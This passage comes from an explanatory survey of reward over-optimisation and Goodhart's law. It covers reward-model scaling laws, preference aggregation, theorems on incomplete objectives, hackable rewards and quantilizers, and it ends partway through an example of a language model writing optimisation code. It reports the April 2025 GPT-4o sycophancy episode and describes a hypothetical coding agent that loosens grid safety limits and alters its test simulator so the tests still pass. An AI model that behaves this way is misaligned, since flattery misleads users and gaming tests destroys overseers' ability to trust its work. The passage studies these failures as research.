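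### Where the true score turns down

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how far a system can optimize for a learned reward before its answers get worse. They needed far more ratings than they could afford to collect from people, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) in place of human raters and called its scores the gold reward. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with this model and used them to train and test smaller proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

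They optimised against each proxy in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, mostly without a divergence penalty. The other was best-of-n selection, in which the language model writes n answers and the system keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Its divergence from the starting model is ln n − (n − 1)/n. Writing d for the square root of the divergence, they found that these curves fitted the average gold reward:

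**best-of-n: gold reward = d(a − b × d)**

**reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(a − b × ln d)**

The starting model scores zero, and the constants a and b differ between the two methods and between reward models. The first curve peaks at d = a/2b and is back at zero at twice that distance. The second peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and is back at zero at about 2.7 times that distance. With the made-up values a = 1 and b = 0.25, best-of-n gives:

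| Answers to choose from (n) | 1 | 10 | 150 | 1,000 | 60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence | 0 | 1.4 | 4.0 | 5.9 | 10.0 |
| Gold reward | 0 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.66 |

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it up to n = 60,000 and found that it still fitted well. This is stronger evidence than a good fit to data already collected. Larger reward models had a smaller b, so optimisation could go further before it did harm. Training on more comparisons also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance.

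Individual answers were much less orderly than the averages. For the prompt "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 answers according to a small proxy was a sponge. The best of 1,000 was a tornado, which had a much higher proxy score but a gold score below zero. The best of 30,000 was a pothole, which the gold model scored slightly above the sponge. Most people would probably disagree with that ranking, but the experiment measures only the gap between the two reward models, not the gap between the gold model and people. Human raters can also be fooled. In an earlier experiment, a robotic hand trained on human feedback learned only to look as if it was grasping a ball.

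To explain the curves, Gao and colleagues used the four kinds of Goodhart failure that David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant had distinguished in 2018:

- Regressional: the proxy is the true score plus random error, so a search for high scores partly selects lucky errors.
- Extremal: a relationship that holds for ordinary answers breaks down for extreme ones. Longer answers may usually be better, but only up to a point.
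- Causal: the proxy and the true score rise together because of something else. Informative answers may be longer, but padding an answer doesn't make it informative.
- Adversarial: the system being trained actively manipulates the proxy.

Random error alone can't explain the downturn. If true quality and the error follow bell curves with equal variance and zero mean, an answer with a proxy score of 3 has an expected true score of 1.5, and a proxy score of 6 raises that to 3. The expected true score rises half as fast as the proxy score, but it never falls. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the decline to extremal failures. They thought their models were too weak to produce adversarial failures, and warned that the curves might not hold for more capable systems.

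Adding the divergence penalty to reinforcement learning raised the proxy score at a given divergence but left the gold score unchanged. The penalty worked like stopping the training early. Gao and colleagues cautioned that this result might depend on their training settings.

### What later work changed

The formula for π\* also lets developers skip the separate reward model. Solving it for the reward gives r(y) = β ln[π\*(y)/π₀(y)] + β ln Z. The Bradley–Terry model uses only differences between rewards, so Z cancels, and developers can fit the language model directly to people's choices. Over-optimisation still happens without a separate reward model. Rafael Rafailov and colleagues found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) that Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning also fits these direct methods, with GPT-4's judgements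 in place of the gold reward. Correcting for the length of answers did not fix the problem and may have made it worse.

Other researchers have trained several reward models and treated an answer cautiously when the models disagree about it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) say in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that such methods can reduce the harm from over-optimisation. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, Singha (2026) also lowered the reward where raters disagreed, but tested this on grids and simulated robots with artificial raters.

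Aouad and colleagues fill a gap left by the 2022 experiment, which found no clean rule for the effect of more comparisons. In their simplified model, the true quality of answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If M is the number of comparisons, K the permitted divergence and p the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt, the average improvement over the starting model cannot exceed:

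**σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})**

M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and provide no information about any others. The best of m draws from a bell curve is, on average, at most √(2 ln m) standard deviations above the mean, and this bound grows very slowly with m. For example, if p is 0.1, 10,000 comparisons allow an improvement of at most 3.9 standard deviations, and 10 million allow 5.4. With 10,000 comparisons, raising K above 7.6 can't raise the 3.9 limit and in practice risks over-optimisation.

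They tested the prediction with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold reward rose roughly as √(ln M), far more slowly than M or √M. For the smallest proxy, plain ln M fitted about as well, so the evidence is stronger for slow growth than for that exact formula. Like the 2022 experiment, this one used a model in place of human raters. It also selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a new policy.

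### A new signal in ChatGPT's reward

Developers usually combine several rewards, so over-optimisation can also start when the weighting of those rewards changes. On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the company trains its models on a set of reward signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The update it discusses added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes favour answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the changes in the update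 together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

OpenAI didn't publish the weights, but invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the primary signal gives an honest answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.3 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal has 30% of the weight, the honest answer scores higher, at 0.79 to 0.69. If it has 50%, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.75 to 0.65. Changing the weight alone switches the optimum once the thumbs signal passes 40%. Pan and colleagues would call this a misweighted reward.

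OpenAI's tests before release mostly looked good. A small group of users seemed to like the new model, but OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the trial shared a fault with the training. The health-care industry had made a similar mistake when it judged algorithms by how well they predicted cost. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the tests specifically measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the model because of the positive results from users.

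The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It has since promised to test for sycophancy and to block a release over behaviour problems even when the measurements look good.

This is OpenAI's own account, and the company calls its explanation of the cause an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI says that each change may have contributed. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Without results from training the model with and without the new signal, outsiders can't tell how much of the effect the signal caused.

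### Whose preferences does the model learn?

Even if every rater answers honestly, different people want different things. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity, income or mood, or the instructions the rater received. The reward model still has to give each answer one score, so it combines the raters' preferences by some rule, whether or not anyone chose that rule.

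They proved that standard training ranks answers by their Borda count, a score from the theory of voting. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers it to a randomly chosen answer. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn evenly from all the answers, and a reward model that can give each answer any score. At the minimum of the training loss, the formula's predicted win rates for an answer must add up to its actual win rates:

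**Σ P(A preferred to each other answer) = Σ actual share of raters preferring A**

Raising an answer's reward raises the left side, so an answer with a higher total on the right gets a higher reward.

In one of their examples, 60% of raters value answer A at 10 and the rest value it at 0. Answer B is worth 3 to 90% of raters and 1 to the others, and everyone values answer C at 2. The raters who value B at 1 also value A at 0. The last column, calculated here for the example, gives the rewards that training would produce if C's is set to zero:

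| Answer | Average value | Beats A | Beats B | Beats C | Borda count | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.0 | – | 60% | 60% | 0.57 | 1.03 |
| B | 2.8 | 40% | – | 90% | 0.60 | 1.17 |
| C | 2.0 | 40% | 10% | – | 0.33 | 0 |

Answer A has the highest average value, and a majority prefers it to each of the others. But B gets the highest reward because it beats C so often. Without C, A would have come first. Adding an answer to the comparison can therefore change the optimum, even when nobody wants that answer.

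Raters also have a reason to misreport their preferences. Everyone who likes A best in this example prefers B to C. If more than a sixth of them claimed to prefer C to B, B's Borda count would fall below A's and the model would learn to give answer A.

The problem disappears if opinions of every answer are spread in the same way around their average. It is most serious when a minority cares much more than the majority. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot with mostly high-income users, who would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US programme for low-income students. If the information is worth −1 point to each of the 80% with high incomes and 20 points to each of the others, it is worth 3.2 points on average, but 80% of users would prefer an answer without it.

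No method can reliably recover such averages from comparisons alone. If half the raters value an answer at 3 and the other half at −1, its average is 1. If the values are 1 and −3, the average is −1. In both cases, raters split 50–50 between this answer and one that everyone values at 0. Numerical ratings would supply the missing information, but only if one person's 20 means the same as another's, and von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities aren't comparable between people in this way. Giving less weight to extreme preferences can also be a safeguard, since catering to the people with the most extreme views could be dangerous.

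Developers can apply other voting rules to the same comparisons. The Copeland rule scores each answer by the number of other answers it beats by majority minus the number it loses to. This rule chooses A in the three-answer example, but it would still leave out the grant information because it also ignores how much people care.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional preference learning, in which the reward model gives each answer a range of possible scores. Developers can treat a wide range as a sign that something missing from the input may be affecting people's choices. To be cautious, the system can also judge an answer by the low end of its range.

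They tested this on data in which some labels marked the more helpful response and others the less harmful one, with nothing to indicate which standard applied. The reward models then scored 187 pairs of responses to prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safeguards, each pair containing a safe response and a harmful one. A standard reward model gave the harmful response the higher score in 25.1% of pairs. Using the low end of the range reduced this to 20.3% in one version of the method and 13.4% in another, while accuracy at judging helpfulness fell by about two percentage points, from 68.2%. The improvement came from this cautious rule, since without it both versions gave the harmful response the higher score more often than the standard model did. The experiment didn't include training a chatbot on the reward models.

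Detecting disagreement doesn't settle whose preference should win. In the grant example, developers may be able to avoid that choice by adding the missing variable, the student's family income, so that the chatbot can give the information to students who need it and leave it out for the rest.

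## From 2018: proofs and experiments on incomplete objectives

Developers can add a missing variable, such as a student's family income in a chatbot's input, only once they notice that it is missing. In 2014 Stuart Russell wrote that if an objective depends on only some of the quantities a system can affect, an optimiser will often push the others to extreme values, and the result can be very bad if people care about one of them. The 200 bouillon cubes in Dantzig's menu and the commute of the car parked on the ramp are examples. But an omission doesn't always do harm. The agents that Pan and colleagues rewarded for staying alive and rarely shooting also earned more of the game points that their reward ignored. Since 2018, researchers have tried to work out when an omission does harm and how strong a search has to be before it does.

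### Four failures and the strength of a search

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, set out the four kinds of failure that Gao and colleagues later used to explain their reward-model curves. A basketball club can run into all of them when it chooses players. The regressional example comes from *Embedded Agency* (2019):

- Regressional: the club drafts players by height alone. Taller people play better on average, but the tallest candidate is usually not the best player.
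- Extremal: extra height helps among people of ordinary size, but many of the tallest people on record had growth disorders that made it hard to walk.
- Causal: good players earn more and wear expensive shoes. Buying expensive shoes for the whole team doesn't make it play better.
- Adversarial: candidates who know that the club selects by height wear thick insoles to the measurement.

*Embedded Agency* suggests that regressional failure is the easiest to deal with, because a club that knows how loosely height and skill are related can allow for it. Extremal failure is harder to anticipate because it can involve a sharp change and appears only when the search is strong enough to reach unusual options.

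One way to measure the strength of a search is in bits. If a share p of all options is at least as good as the one the search found, the search's optimisation power is log₂(1/p) bits. Finding the best of 1,000 equally likely options takes about 10 bits, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Each further bit halves the share of options that are at least as good as the one found.

A made-up example shows how more power can make the result worse. Suppose the true quality of ordinary options follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the proxy score equals the true quality. One option in 1,000, however, triggers a bug that gives it a score of 10. The search returns the option with the highest score. The table gives the average true quality of that option, depending on what the options with the bug are really worth:

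| Options searched | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimisation power in bits | 3.3 | 6.6 | 10.0 | 13.3 |
| True quality if bug options are worth 0 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| True quality if bug options are worth −5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | −2.0 | −5.0 |

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call Goodhart's law weak when over-optimising a measure is useless for the true goal, and strong when it is harmful. They prove that which form occurs depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between goal and measure, meaning how common very large gaps are. Harm is more likely when the tail is long. Tails are hard for a designer to see. In this example, someone who checks 100 random options by hand has a 90% chance of missing the bug.

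### What happens to the attributes nobody mentions

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, turned Russell's remark into a model with theorems. A state of the world is a list of L attributes that a person cares about, s = (s₁, …, s_L). The model has these parts:

- The person's true utility U(s) is continuous and rises with every attribute.
- Resources are limited. A state is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is continuous and also rises with every attribute, so the attributes compete.
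- Each attribute has a floor that it can't fall below.
- The person gives a robot a proxy that depends on only J of the attributes, with J less than L. It is continuous and rises with each of them.
- The robot changes the state gradually and eventually gets as close as possible to the highest proxy value available.

Their example is a system that recommends content. The designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The designer can measure revenue easily and engagement quality with some effort, so the proxy includes only those two.

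Suppose revenue and engagement quality, the two attributes in the proxy, start at 3 and the other two at about 6.4, for a total of 18.8. As the system moves resources towards the first two, the total rises to 20, when all four are at 5. If no attribute can drop below zero, the total then falls to 14.1, with each proxy attribute at 7.1 and the others at zero. When Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell plotted their own version, true utility also rose and then fell, whichever two attributes they put in the proxy.

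Their first theorem is that if the robot settles in some final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its lowest possible value. If one were higher, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, so the state would not be final. Russell claimed that this often happens, and the theorem shows that it always happens when more of every attribute is better, all attributes compete for the same resources, and the robot reaches a final state.

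Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that an extreme value isn't necessarily a bad outcome, and their second theorem gives the condition under which it is. For every utility level u, the set of feasible states with true utility of at least u must be compact, which here means that it includes its edges and doesn't stretch to infinity in any direction. Loosely, any large enough change to the world is either impossible or undesirable. When the condition holds, the damage is limited only by the floor on the attribute missing from the proxy. More precisely, the condition holds if and only if, for every level u, every proxy of this kind and every attribute missing from it, **true utility ends at or below u whenever that attribute's floor is low enough**.

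Two attributes are enough to see this happen. Let the constraint be exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) ≤ 2, let true utility be s₁ + s₂, and let the proxy be s₁ alone. The robot starts at (0, 0), which is already the best feasible state, with a utility of 0. Neither attribute can exceed ln 2, or about 0.693, so a state with a utility of at least u can't have either attribute below u − 0.693. The set is therefore bounded, and the theorem applies. The robot lowers s₂ to its floor and raises s₁ as far as the constraint allows:

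| Floor on s₂ | Final s₁ (the proxy) | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.690 | −4.31 |
| −50 | 0.693 | −49.31 |

Lowering the floor from −5 to −50 lets the robot raise the proxy by a further 0.003 and leaves the person another 45 worse off. The robot does this because its objective gives s₂ zero weight, so it will accept any loss of s₂ for any gain in the proxy.

The result changes if the attributes trade off at a constant rate. Suppose the constraint is s₁ + s₂ ≤ 2 and the robot starts at (1, 1), where true utility is 2. If s₂ can't fall below −50, the robot ends at (52, −50), where true utility is still 2, so the person has lost nothing even though the omitted attribute is at its minimum. Unlimited damage requires something like diminishing returns, where each further sacrifice yields a smaller gain. Diminishing returns are common in ordinary life, where a tenth hour of work is usually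 worth less than the first and takes away more sleep, but they are an assumption about the world that doesn't follow from the model.

### Two remedies and what they require

One remedy is to stop the robot from changing anything the proxy leaves out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the omitted attributes stay constant, and the proxy equals true utility with those attributes fixed at their current values, every gain in the proxy is an equal gain in true utility. In the two-attribute example, a robot starting at (0, 0) would stay there. But this requires the robot to hold constant attributes that nobody has listed. Researchers have instead tried penalising changes to the world in general, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect will remain hard to do reliably.

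Their other remedy is to let people revise the proxy as the robot works. The choice of attributes then depends on their sensitivity, which is the extra utility per unit of resources spent on an attribute:

**sensitivity of sᵢ = (∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)**

Suppose the robot in the exponential example starts at s₁ = −2 and s₂ = 0.62, where true utility is about −1.4. The sensitivity of s₁ is 7.4 and that of s₂ is 0.5, so the person puts s₁ in the proxy. This proxy caused all the damage earlier, but here it is the right one to use until the two sensitivities are equal. They approach each other as the robot raises s₁ and become equal at (0, 0), where true utility has risen to 0 and the person should stop the robot.

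In general, if the proxy contains the most sensitive attributes, true utility rises with the proxy at first. This guarantee requires an efficient robot, which lowers an omitted attribute only when that helps the proxy. A robot that wasted resources could destroy a large amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain, and the only safe instruction would be to switch it off immediately. The robot must also work slowly enough for people to react, which was Wiener's condition for keeping a machine under control.

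Combining the two remedies works even better. In each round, people name the most and least sensitive attributes, and the robot improves the balance between them while holding everything else constant. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this process reaches the best feasible state if true utility is concave and the constraint is convex. But the process relies on the assumptions behind both remedies, and people must know the sensitivity of every attribute, including those outside the proxy. The approach therefore helps people who can't write everything into the objective at once more than people who have never noticed that an attribute matters.

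### When is a proxy safe to improve?

These theorems are about what happens when a robot optimises to the limit. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked whether any improvement on the proxy, large or small, could make things worse. Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the expected returns of a policy π under two reward functions. The pair is hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that:

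**J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)**

So a proxy is unhackable only if raising it never lowers the true return. Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose each clean room has a true value of 1. If the proxy gives 1 for the attic and nothing for the other rooms, it is hackable, because cleaning only the attic scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the other two rooms but is worth less. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom equally and gives nothing for the kitchen, no set of clean rooms scores higher on the proxy than another set that is worth more.

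Whether a proxy can safely round off differences in value also depends on the true values. A proxy that gives 1 for each clean room is unhackable if the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the proxy becomes hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic and bedroom, which are together worth 2.5, higher than cleaning only the kitchen.

All this assumes that the robot either always or never cleans a given room. If it can also act at random, even the proxy that omits only the kitchen fails. A robot that always cleans just the attic and bedroom scores 2 on both the proxy and the true reward. One that always cleans the attic and kitchen, and cleans the bedroom with 90% probability, averages 1.9 on the proxy and 2.9 on the true reward.

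The main theorem is that, over the set of all policies, including random ones, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same return. Expected return depends linearly on how often a policy takes each action in each state, so policies that tie on a reward lie along parallel lines, or flat surfaces if there are many actions. If two rewards rank policies differently, their lines run in different directions, and some small change to a policy raises its return on one reward and lowers it on the other. Considering only policies that score close to the maximum doesn't prevent this, because that set still has room for small changes in every direction.

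Skalse and colleagues prove that for any finite set of policies, there is always an unhackable proxy that isn't constant and doesn't rank the policies exactly as the true reward does. But identifying such a proxy requires knowing the true reward.

If the true reward covers everything that people value, a reward for a narrow task is almost certain to be hackable. Skalse and colleagues think this may make their definition too strict. For example, a dishwashing reward would be hackable because a policy could wash no dishes and solve climate change, but an agent learning to wash dishes is unlikely to find that policy. They also stress that a hackable reward won't necessarily be hacked.

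*Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a looser definition, which uses a base policy, such as ordinary human driving, for comparison. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under the base policy, and it is hackable if maximising it gives a lower true return than the base policy does. Suppose the robot's base policy is to clean each room half the time, for a true return of 1.5. Optimising for the attic and bedroom gives a true return of at least 2, so that proxy is no longer hackable. Optimising for the attic alone may give only 1, so that proxy is still hackable. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) presents a method for learning a proxy and proves that the resulting proxy is not hackable in this looser sense.

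### Nine flawed rewards

Proofs like these can show that damage is possible, but finding out how often it happens takes experiments. Pan and colleagues trained agents on nine flawed rewards in four simulations and measured the true reward separately. They varied the agents' optimisation power, by which they mean the range of policies an agent can effectively search. Mostly they did so by making the neural networks larger, by a factor of between a hundred and ten thousand. The results were:

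| Simulation | Kind of flaw | What the reward got wrong | Did the true reward fall? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Weights | too small a penalty on acceleration | no |
| Traffic | Weights | too small a penalty on lane changes | yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Concept | average speed in place of commute time | yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Scope | speed monitored only near the merge | yes, suddenly |
| Epidemic | Weights | too small a cost for poor health | no |
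| Epidemic | Concept | political cost ignored | yes, suddenly |
| River flight | Weights | too little weight on smooth movement | no |
| River flight | Concept | a penalty for shooting | no |
| Insulin dosing | Concept | health risk in place of cost | yes, gradually |

Wrong weights did harm in one of four cases, a wrong concept in three of four, and wrong scope in the only case tested. Nine cases that the researchers designed themselves are too few to establish this ordering, though it makes sense because a quantity with too little weight still counts toward the objective.

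The sudden drops are more worrying. One came from the car parked on the ramp. In the epidemic simulation, larger networks imposed distancing rules much earlier than smaller ones. This kept hospital use and the average severity of the rules low, but people would have faced strict rules while they could see few signs of illness, and the reward ignored the political consequences. In cases like these, someone who measured the true reward for small networks and extended the trend would not have predicted the drop.

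Training time and the precision of the agent's control also mattered. Larger networks did no harm under the reward that put too little weight on smooth movement. But when Pan and colleagues trained an agent on that reward for longer, the true reward rose at first and then fell. In the traffic simulation, letting the agent control the car more precisely left the proxy about the same and lowered the true reward.

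Whether the insulin result is a failure depends on whose objective counts as the true one. Larger networks lowered the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues counted this as a failure for a patient who wants the cheapest treatment. They priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and insulin at $0.32 a unit, so avoiding one visit saves the price of about 4,200 units, but the larger networks' treatment still cost more overall. A patient with good insurance might consider the same policy an improvement.

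In most of the cases, the proxy and true reward were strongly and positively correlated, so checking for a low correlation would not have given a warning. The correlation was negative only when average speed replaced commute time. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted smaller network. One detector ranked a bad epidemic policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one 88% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The other two did so 45% and 60% of the time. Every detector scored below 60% on at least one task.

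### How much information does a safe objective need?

Developers can usually repair a flawed reward once they have seen the failure. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that such repairs stop working for very capable systems, because there are too many possible failures to rule out in advance. They consider fixed objectives that score only outcomes, not the actions that led to them.

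Their example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes tests in a simulator. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent therefore loosens the limits, then changes the simulator so that the tests still pass. Recorded outages fall, but the grid is now at risk of a disastrous blackout.

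The theorem compares two agents. The first knows nothing about its goal or its surroundings, so it acts more or less at random. A humanoid robot with an untrained network, for example, falls over and lies on the floor, which is useless but safe. The best expected true reward for such an agent is V₀. The second agent knows everything about its surroundings but maximises an arbitrary reward function, so it may rearrange the world in ways that nobody wants. Its best expected true reward is V̄, and the standard deviation of that reward is σ̄. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy assume that V̄ is close to zero and well below V₀. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V† that lies between V̄ + σ̄/2 and V₀.

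Suppose a fully capable agent maximises a proxy and still performs at least as well as V†. The theorem sets a minimum for the number of bits of information that the proxy must contain about the true reward:

**bits needed ≥ (1/p) × D(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2)**

D(a ‖ b) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities a and b. The divergence is large when safe outcomes are rare. The number p is the highest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could deliberately bring about any one outcome. It matters because the designer writes the proxy without knowing which outcomes will be attainable. If each outcome is attainable one time in a million, the proxy must in effect rank about a million safe outcomes above the unsafe ones before the agent can expect to reach a safe one.

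For example, let V† be 0.5 and V̄ + σ̄/2 be 0.001. D is then about 4 bits, and if p is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 4 million bits. Each time a person chooses between two answers, they supply at most one bit, so the proxy would require at least 4 million comparisons, 40 times as many as Gao and colleagues generated for their experiment. But 4 million bits is only half a megabyte, and a reward model built on a language model also starts with whatever information about what people want it has learned from its training text.

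Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy suggest much larger numbers. Specifying one outcome for the coding agent might take terabytes, because an outcome is a complete record of future prompts, data and logs, and the agent might need millions or billions of such outcomes. These numbers are illustrations, not measurements, and the strength of the conclusion depends on them.

It also depends on how well the agent can generalise. The theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one blackout is bad gives no information about any other blackout. A second version allows groups of outcomes with the same reward, and p becomes the best chance of reaching any single group. If some group were attainable half the time, the minimum in the example above would fall from 4 million bits to 8 bits. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy argue that similar outcomes tend to be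 attainable or unattainable together, so grouping them wouldn't raise p by much, and they leave a fuller treatment of generalisation to future work. Their argument seems reasonable for groups of nearly identical logs, but less so for a broad group such as "the grid keeps running and nobody has touched the safety limits".

### Trained networks and textbook optimisers

There is a common objection to proofs of this kind. They describe an agent that finds the best policy under its objective, and training a neural network doesn't produce one. *Take Goodhart Seriously* supports the premise. It divides a trained model's shortfall from the true optimum of its training objective into three parts:

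- Approximation error: the network can't represent the best solution exactly.
- Estimation error: the training data differ from the situations that the model will meet.
- Optimisation error: training stops before it finds the best settings for those data.

None of the three is ever negative, so the model satisfies its objective only if all of them are zero, which doesn't happen in practice.

The objection applies to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, who assume that the robot eventually gets as close as possible to the highest proxy value. Stopping early makes a large difference in the exponential example. With a floor of −50, true utility is about −1.4 if the robot stops at 90% of the possible gain in s₁, −3.6 if it stops at 99%, and −49.3 if it reaches the highest proxy value. Stopping early still does some damage, but almost all of the loss comes from the last 1% of the gain.

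Skalse and colleagues chose their definition partly because deep reinforcement learning often fails to find the optimum. The definition covers any step that improves the proxy, so a hackable proxy remains hackable when training is imperfect, although the agent may never take the harmful step. The results of Pan and colleagues don't depend on finding the optimum either. They trained ordinary networks on nine proxy rewards that covered all three kinds of error, and five of these still led to a lower true reward.

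Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy make the strongest assumption about optimisation, because their agent maximises the proxy with full knowledge of its environment. They acknowledge that developers often stop training early and then deploy a model with fixed parameters, which isn't explicitly optimising anything. They leave open whether such a model might still behave as if it were pursuing an objective.

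*Take Goodhart Seriously* draws the opposite conclusion from the same errors. It argues that they add to the gap between what developers want and what a model does, and that nobody can tell in advance whether this gap is the kind that leads to harm under strong optimisation. It therefore calls for a limit on how far developers optimise general-purpose systems. The argument supports caution better than it supports a prediction of harm, because being unable to rule out a harmful gap is not evidence of one, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang's result depends on the tail of the gap's distribution.

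### Limiting the search

If most of the damage comes from the last stretch of optimisation, a system could optimise less. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy prove that some restraint can make a poor proxy useful. Their restrained agent maximises the proxy minus a penalty for moving away from the best uninformed policies, much like the divergence penalty for chatbots. As long as some of those policies turn out better than others, there is some proxy and some strength of optimisation at which the agent does better than V₀, however little information the designer can supply. They call this Goldilocks' law. The theorem doesn't help a designer find the right strength.

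In 2016 Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer, a form of restraint with a more definite guarantee. It needs a base distribution, a way of generating options that people already consider reasonably safe, such as imitating what a human worker would do. A 1% quantilizer picks at random from the 1% of that distribution that scores highest on the proxy. In practice, a program could generate 1,000 options, keep the 10 with the highest scores and choose one of them at random.

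Within the top 1%, each option is 100 times as likely as it was in the base distribution, and all the others have a probability of zero. So nothing becomes more than 100 times as likely. For a quantilizer that uses the top share q, and for any cost that is never negative, this gives:

**expected cost ≤ (1/q) × expected cost under the base distribution**

The bound holds for every such cost, including costs the designer never thought of. This is its main advantage for incomplete objectives, because no one has to list the missing variables. Simon's satisficer may accept a bizarre option if it scores well enough, while a quantilizer is unlikely to pick anything very rare in the base distribution.

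In the example of the bug, one option in 1,000 scores 10 but is really worth −5. A 10% quantilizer picks such an option 1% of the time, and its average true quality is 1.7. A 1% quantilizer picks one 10% of the time but chooses better options otherwise, so its average is 1.9. A 0.1% quantilizer always picks one and gets −5. The designer still has to choose q without knowing how common the bug is, but can use the bound to see how much risk each choice carries.

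The divergence penalty for chatbots protects less well against a single large error than a quantilizer does. If the starting model gave an overrated answer once in a million times, that answer could become almost certain when the penalty was low. A 1% quantilizer would give it at most once in 10,000 times.

The guarantee depends on how safe the base distribution is. If people following their usual practice cause a serious accident once in 200 attempts, the bound for a 1% quantilizer allows one in every two attempts. The guarantee also weakens quickly over a series of decisions. An agent that picks each of ten successive actions from the top 10% can make a particular sequence up to 10 billion times as likely as it was under the base distribution, so the designer would have to quantilize whole plans rather than single actions.

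The limit also applies to good options. If a human researcher had one chance in a trillion of writing down a cure for some cancer, a 1% quantilizer would have at most one in ten billion. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy see the same problem in any method that constrains capabilities, because very capable systems are promising for doing things that people don't know how to do. They suggest that systems instead keep learning what people want while they work, by asking questions and getting feedback on their actions.

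## From 2022: language models that write the optimisation problem

Quantilizers and divergence penalties limit how hard a system pursues an objective, but someone still has to write the objective. Since 2022, researchers have tried to have language models write it. A user describes a problem in ordinary words, and the model writes the decision variables, the objective function and the constraints, followed by code that passes them to a solver. Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin (2026) say in *Let's Have a Conversation* that finding the right problem is often harder in practice than solving it. Finding it has traditionally taken many meetings between the people who need a decision and specialists in operations research, the field that applies optimisation to practical decisions.

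### From a description to a solver

Here is a short made-up problem:

> A workshop makes tables and chairs. A table earns $60 and takes 3 hours to make. A chair earns $25 and takes 1 hour. The workshop has 40 hours of labour a week, and demand for chairs is 10 a week. What should it make?

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *SolverLLM*, divide the work into formulating the problem, generating code and running it. To formulate this problem, a model has to notice that the workshop controls two quantities, the number of tables t and the number of chairs c. The objective is the week's earnings. One constraint covers labour, and another covers chairs, if the workshop can't sell more than 10 of them:

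```
maximise     60t + 25c
subject to   3t + c ≤ 40
             c ≤ 10
             t and c are whole numbers, zero or more
```

The model then translates this into code. For Gurobi, a widely used commercial solver, the main lines in Python are:

```
m = Model()
t = m.addVar(vtype=GRB.INTEGER)
c = m.addVar(vtype=GRB.INTEGER, ub=10)
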